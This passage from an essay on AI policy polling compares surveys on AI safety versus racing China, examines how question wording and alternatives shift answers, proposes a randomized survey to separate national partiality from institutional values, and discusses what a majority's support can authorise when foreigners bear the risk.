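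The more popular option resembles a treaty because it would restrain America as well as China. But it relies on American strength and wouldn't need China's agreement. Someone could support this option and still reject a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Others might prefer the treaty because they don't want America to police the world. A useful survey question would describe what each side gives up and how each could check on the other.

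### How wording changes the answers

Pollsters often make people choose between caution and speed, but they describe the drawback of caution differently. Fox News asked registered voters to choose between careful AI development and rapid progress "to stay ahead of countries like China", according to Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose between stricter rules and keeping America's lead over China. A majority chose the rules, according to Swartz in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

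Respondents to a Politico survey in September 2026 were less cautious. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the finding that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet they were split on whether it was acceptable to reduce that risk by slowing down and potentially falling behind.

| Poll | What caution means | Price of caution | Result |
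|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Independent safety standards | Slower development | 86% for, 9% against |
| Gallup, in Vigers and Lall | Keeping rules for safety and data security | Slower development | 80% for, 9% for speed |
| Fox News, in Balara | Careful development | Less effort to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% for, 20% for speed |
| Change Research, in Swartz | Stricter rules | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for |
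| Politico, in Goddard | Slowing down | Possibly falling behind | Split |

Naming China may make speed more popular, since 20% chose it in the Fox poll, which named China, and only 9% in Gallup's, which didn't. But 11% of Gallup's respondents were unsure, while nearly everyone in the Fox poll picked a side, so some of the difference may come from people without a firm opinion. The prospect of falling behind seems to matter more than whether a question names China, since people readily accept a delay but are less willing to accept losing. The polls also differ in date, sample and the cautious option they offered, so the comparison is only suggestive.

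"Falling behind" is vague too. It could mean that Chinese chatbots become slightly better than American ones, or that China becomes able to disarm the United States, so two people who give opposite answers may be imagining different things.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, voters' support for banning AI more powerful than today's depended heavily on the alternative offered. They preferred a ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but only 21% chose a ban when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

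The same survey tested an identically worded ban on local data centres against two alternatives. Of those surveyed, 57% chose the ban over data centres with no AI-specific rules, and 38% chose it over data centres with safety rules and support for workers. The 19-point drop isn't purely an effect of wording, because the second alternative is a better policy. Measuring it properly would also require assigning each voter at random to one version, since people who see both may adjust their second answer to fit the first.

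The Politico poll shows that mentioning catastrophe doesn't settle the question either. People could call AI destroying humanity a real possibility whether they think the chance is 1% or 50%. The kind of catastrophe they have in mind also matters. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Someone who mainly fears misuse may want America to lead so that a hostile government doesn't, while someone who mainly fears runaway AI has less reason to care who builds it.

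The AI Policy Institute got its highest figures by asking people to agree or disagree with a statement. For example, 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with statements in polls, especially when they aren't told of any downside. The institute also recruited respondents from online panels that anyone could join, so they may be less typical of the public than a random sample would be.

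### Why people want their country to lead

Questions about the importance of leadership don't distinguish partiality from a better-values claim or from fear of China.

RAND tried to infer people's motives from their familiarity with AI. Those who were more familiar with it rated American leadership as more important, even after RAND controlled for sex, education and age, but they weren't noticeably more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that many Americans want to lead in order to seize AI's opportunities, and that their worry about China comes from a broader sense of rivalry. RAND may be right, but people who are familiar with AI may also work in technology, own shares in AI companies or read more news about the race, and any of these could make American leadership seem more important. And people who want to seize AI's opportunities may want them for themselves, their compatriots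 or everyone.

Fear is probably part of the explanation. Vigers and Lall's *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* reports that 87% of Americans think foreign governments are at least somewhat likely to attack the United States with AI. The question covered the next 20 years, and 43% called such attacks very likely, according to Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025). Age differences also fit this explanation. Young adults care less about leading in AI, and 59% of Generation Z favoured cooperation with China in 2025, compared with 48% of baby boomers, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*. But young people may also be less partial to their country, which would produce the same pattern.

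The polls also don't measure how much people care about foreigners. In Pew's survey, 51% expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and 7% expected it to narrow. Cosmopolitans and nationalists could make the same prediction, even though cosmopolitans would regret a wider gap and nationalists might not mind.

### A question that would separate the reasons

To isolate partiality, a pollster could change which nation leads and keep everything else the same. Each respondent would see one version of the following question, chosen at random:

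> Imagine that in 2035 one country has the most capable AI in the world. It has independent courts and a free press. Inspectors whom you trust have confirmed that it cannot use its AI to attack or threaten anyone. It shares the benefits equally with people everywhere. The country is [the United States / Canada / China]. From 0 (not at all) to 10 (very much), how much would you want this country to be the leader?

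For half of the respondents, the government would control the courts and the press, and the rest of the description would stay the same. The average answers of Americans might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Leading country | Free courts and press | Government control of both |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 5 |
| Canada | 7 | 4 |
| China | 6 | 3 |

Americans rate any country's leadership 3 points higher if it has free institutions, which measures the appeal of better values. They rate their own country 1 point above an equally free Canada, which suggests partiality. They rate China 1 point below an equally free Canada, perhaps because they distrust China whatever its institutions. On average they would rather have a free China lead than an unfree America, so they pass the switch test despite being somewhat partial.

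The survey would need to be fairly large. If it put 500 people in each of the six groups, and answers within a group had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the difference between two groups would have a margin of error of about 0.3 points. The survey could then detect a difference of 1 point but not one of 0.1 points.

The main difficulty is that respondents may not believe the description. An American who reads about a free and peaceful China may still picture today's China, and her fear would then look like partiality. The pollster should therefore ask her afterwards how likely she thinks the China in the description would be to attack others. The pollster could also omit the sentence about inspectors for some respondents, to see how much fear adds to apparent partiality.

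Running the same survey in Brazil, a third country, could help test whether the Americans' answer reflects partiality. If Brazilians also rated a free America 1 point above a free Canada, the Americans' answer might instead reflect a belief that America has more experience of leading. If Brazilians rated the two equally, partiality would be the better explanation. A survey in China could show whether Chinese people favour their own country to a similar extent, if they felt free to answer honestly.

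### What a majority can authorise

Suppose a careful poll found that 60% of Americans would accept an added 1% risk of a worldwide catastrophe to beat China in AI. One could argue on democratic grounds that the president should follow them, because an official who overrules the public substitutes her own judgement for theirs. That argument is strong for income tax, since most people who pay it can vote, but much weaker here because nearly all the people at risk live abroad and have no vote.

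Winning an election doesn't by itself give a president consent for such a gamble, and a poll gives him even less. Voters can at least hear objections during a campaign, and they know their choice will have consequences, while a poll respondent may spend ten seconds on a question she has never thought about. A narrow majority in one poll is a very weak basis for risking anyone's life if the share who want to ban a data centre can fall by 19 points when the alternative changes.

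If everyone at risk had a vote, the result could easily change. Suppose 60% of 340 million Americans favoured the race and 60% of 8 billion foreigners opposed it. Only about 41% of all these people would be in favour. But even a worldwide majority couldn't authorise everything. If it voted to test the most dangerous systems in Nevada, where an accident would mostly kill Americans, they could reasonably object that being outnumbered doesn't cancel their rights. Peruvians can object on the same grounds when an American majority supports a policy that puts them at risk.

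Using majority support among Americans to justify an AI race would also face the symmetry problem, because a Chinese majority could equally claim to authorise its government to endanger Americans.

Majority support for restraint has more authority, because people who accept slower development are mostly giving up their own benefits. When 86% of adults support safety standards even if they slow AI down, a president can't easily reject those standards by citing a duty to carry out the public's wishes. Restraint can still hurt foreigners, for example by delaying a malaria drug. But a government usually needs less justification for withholding a benefit than for creating a danger, and it could make up for some of the delay by paying for existing treatments.

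Polls are also better evidence of what people want than of what is true. If 36% of Americans think China is ahead in AI and 63% think AI could destroy humanity, neither figure shows that they are right. A government should ask the public which risks are worth taking and independent experts how large those risks are.

Pollsters could also survey people abroad. In Peru, for example, they could describe a possible American AI programme, its estimated risk and the share of the benefits that Peruvians would receive, and ask whether respondents would accept it. A clear no would make it hard for an American president to claim that he was taking the risk for everyone's sake, though a yes from most Peruvians wouldn't amount to consent from the rest.
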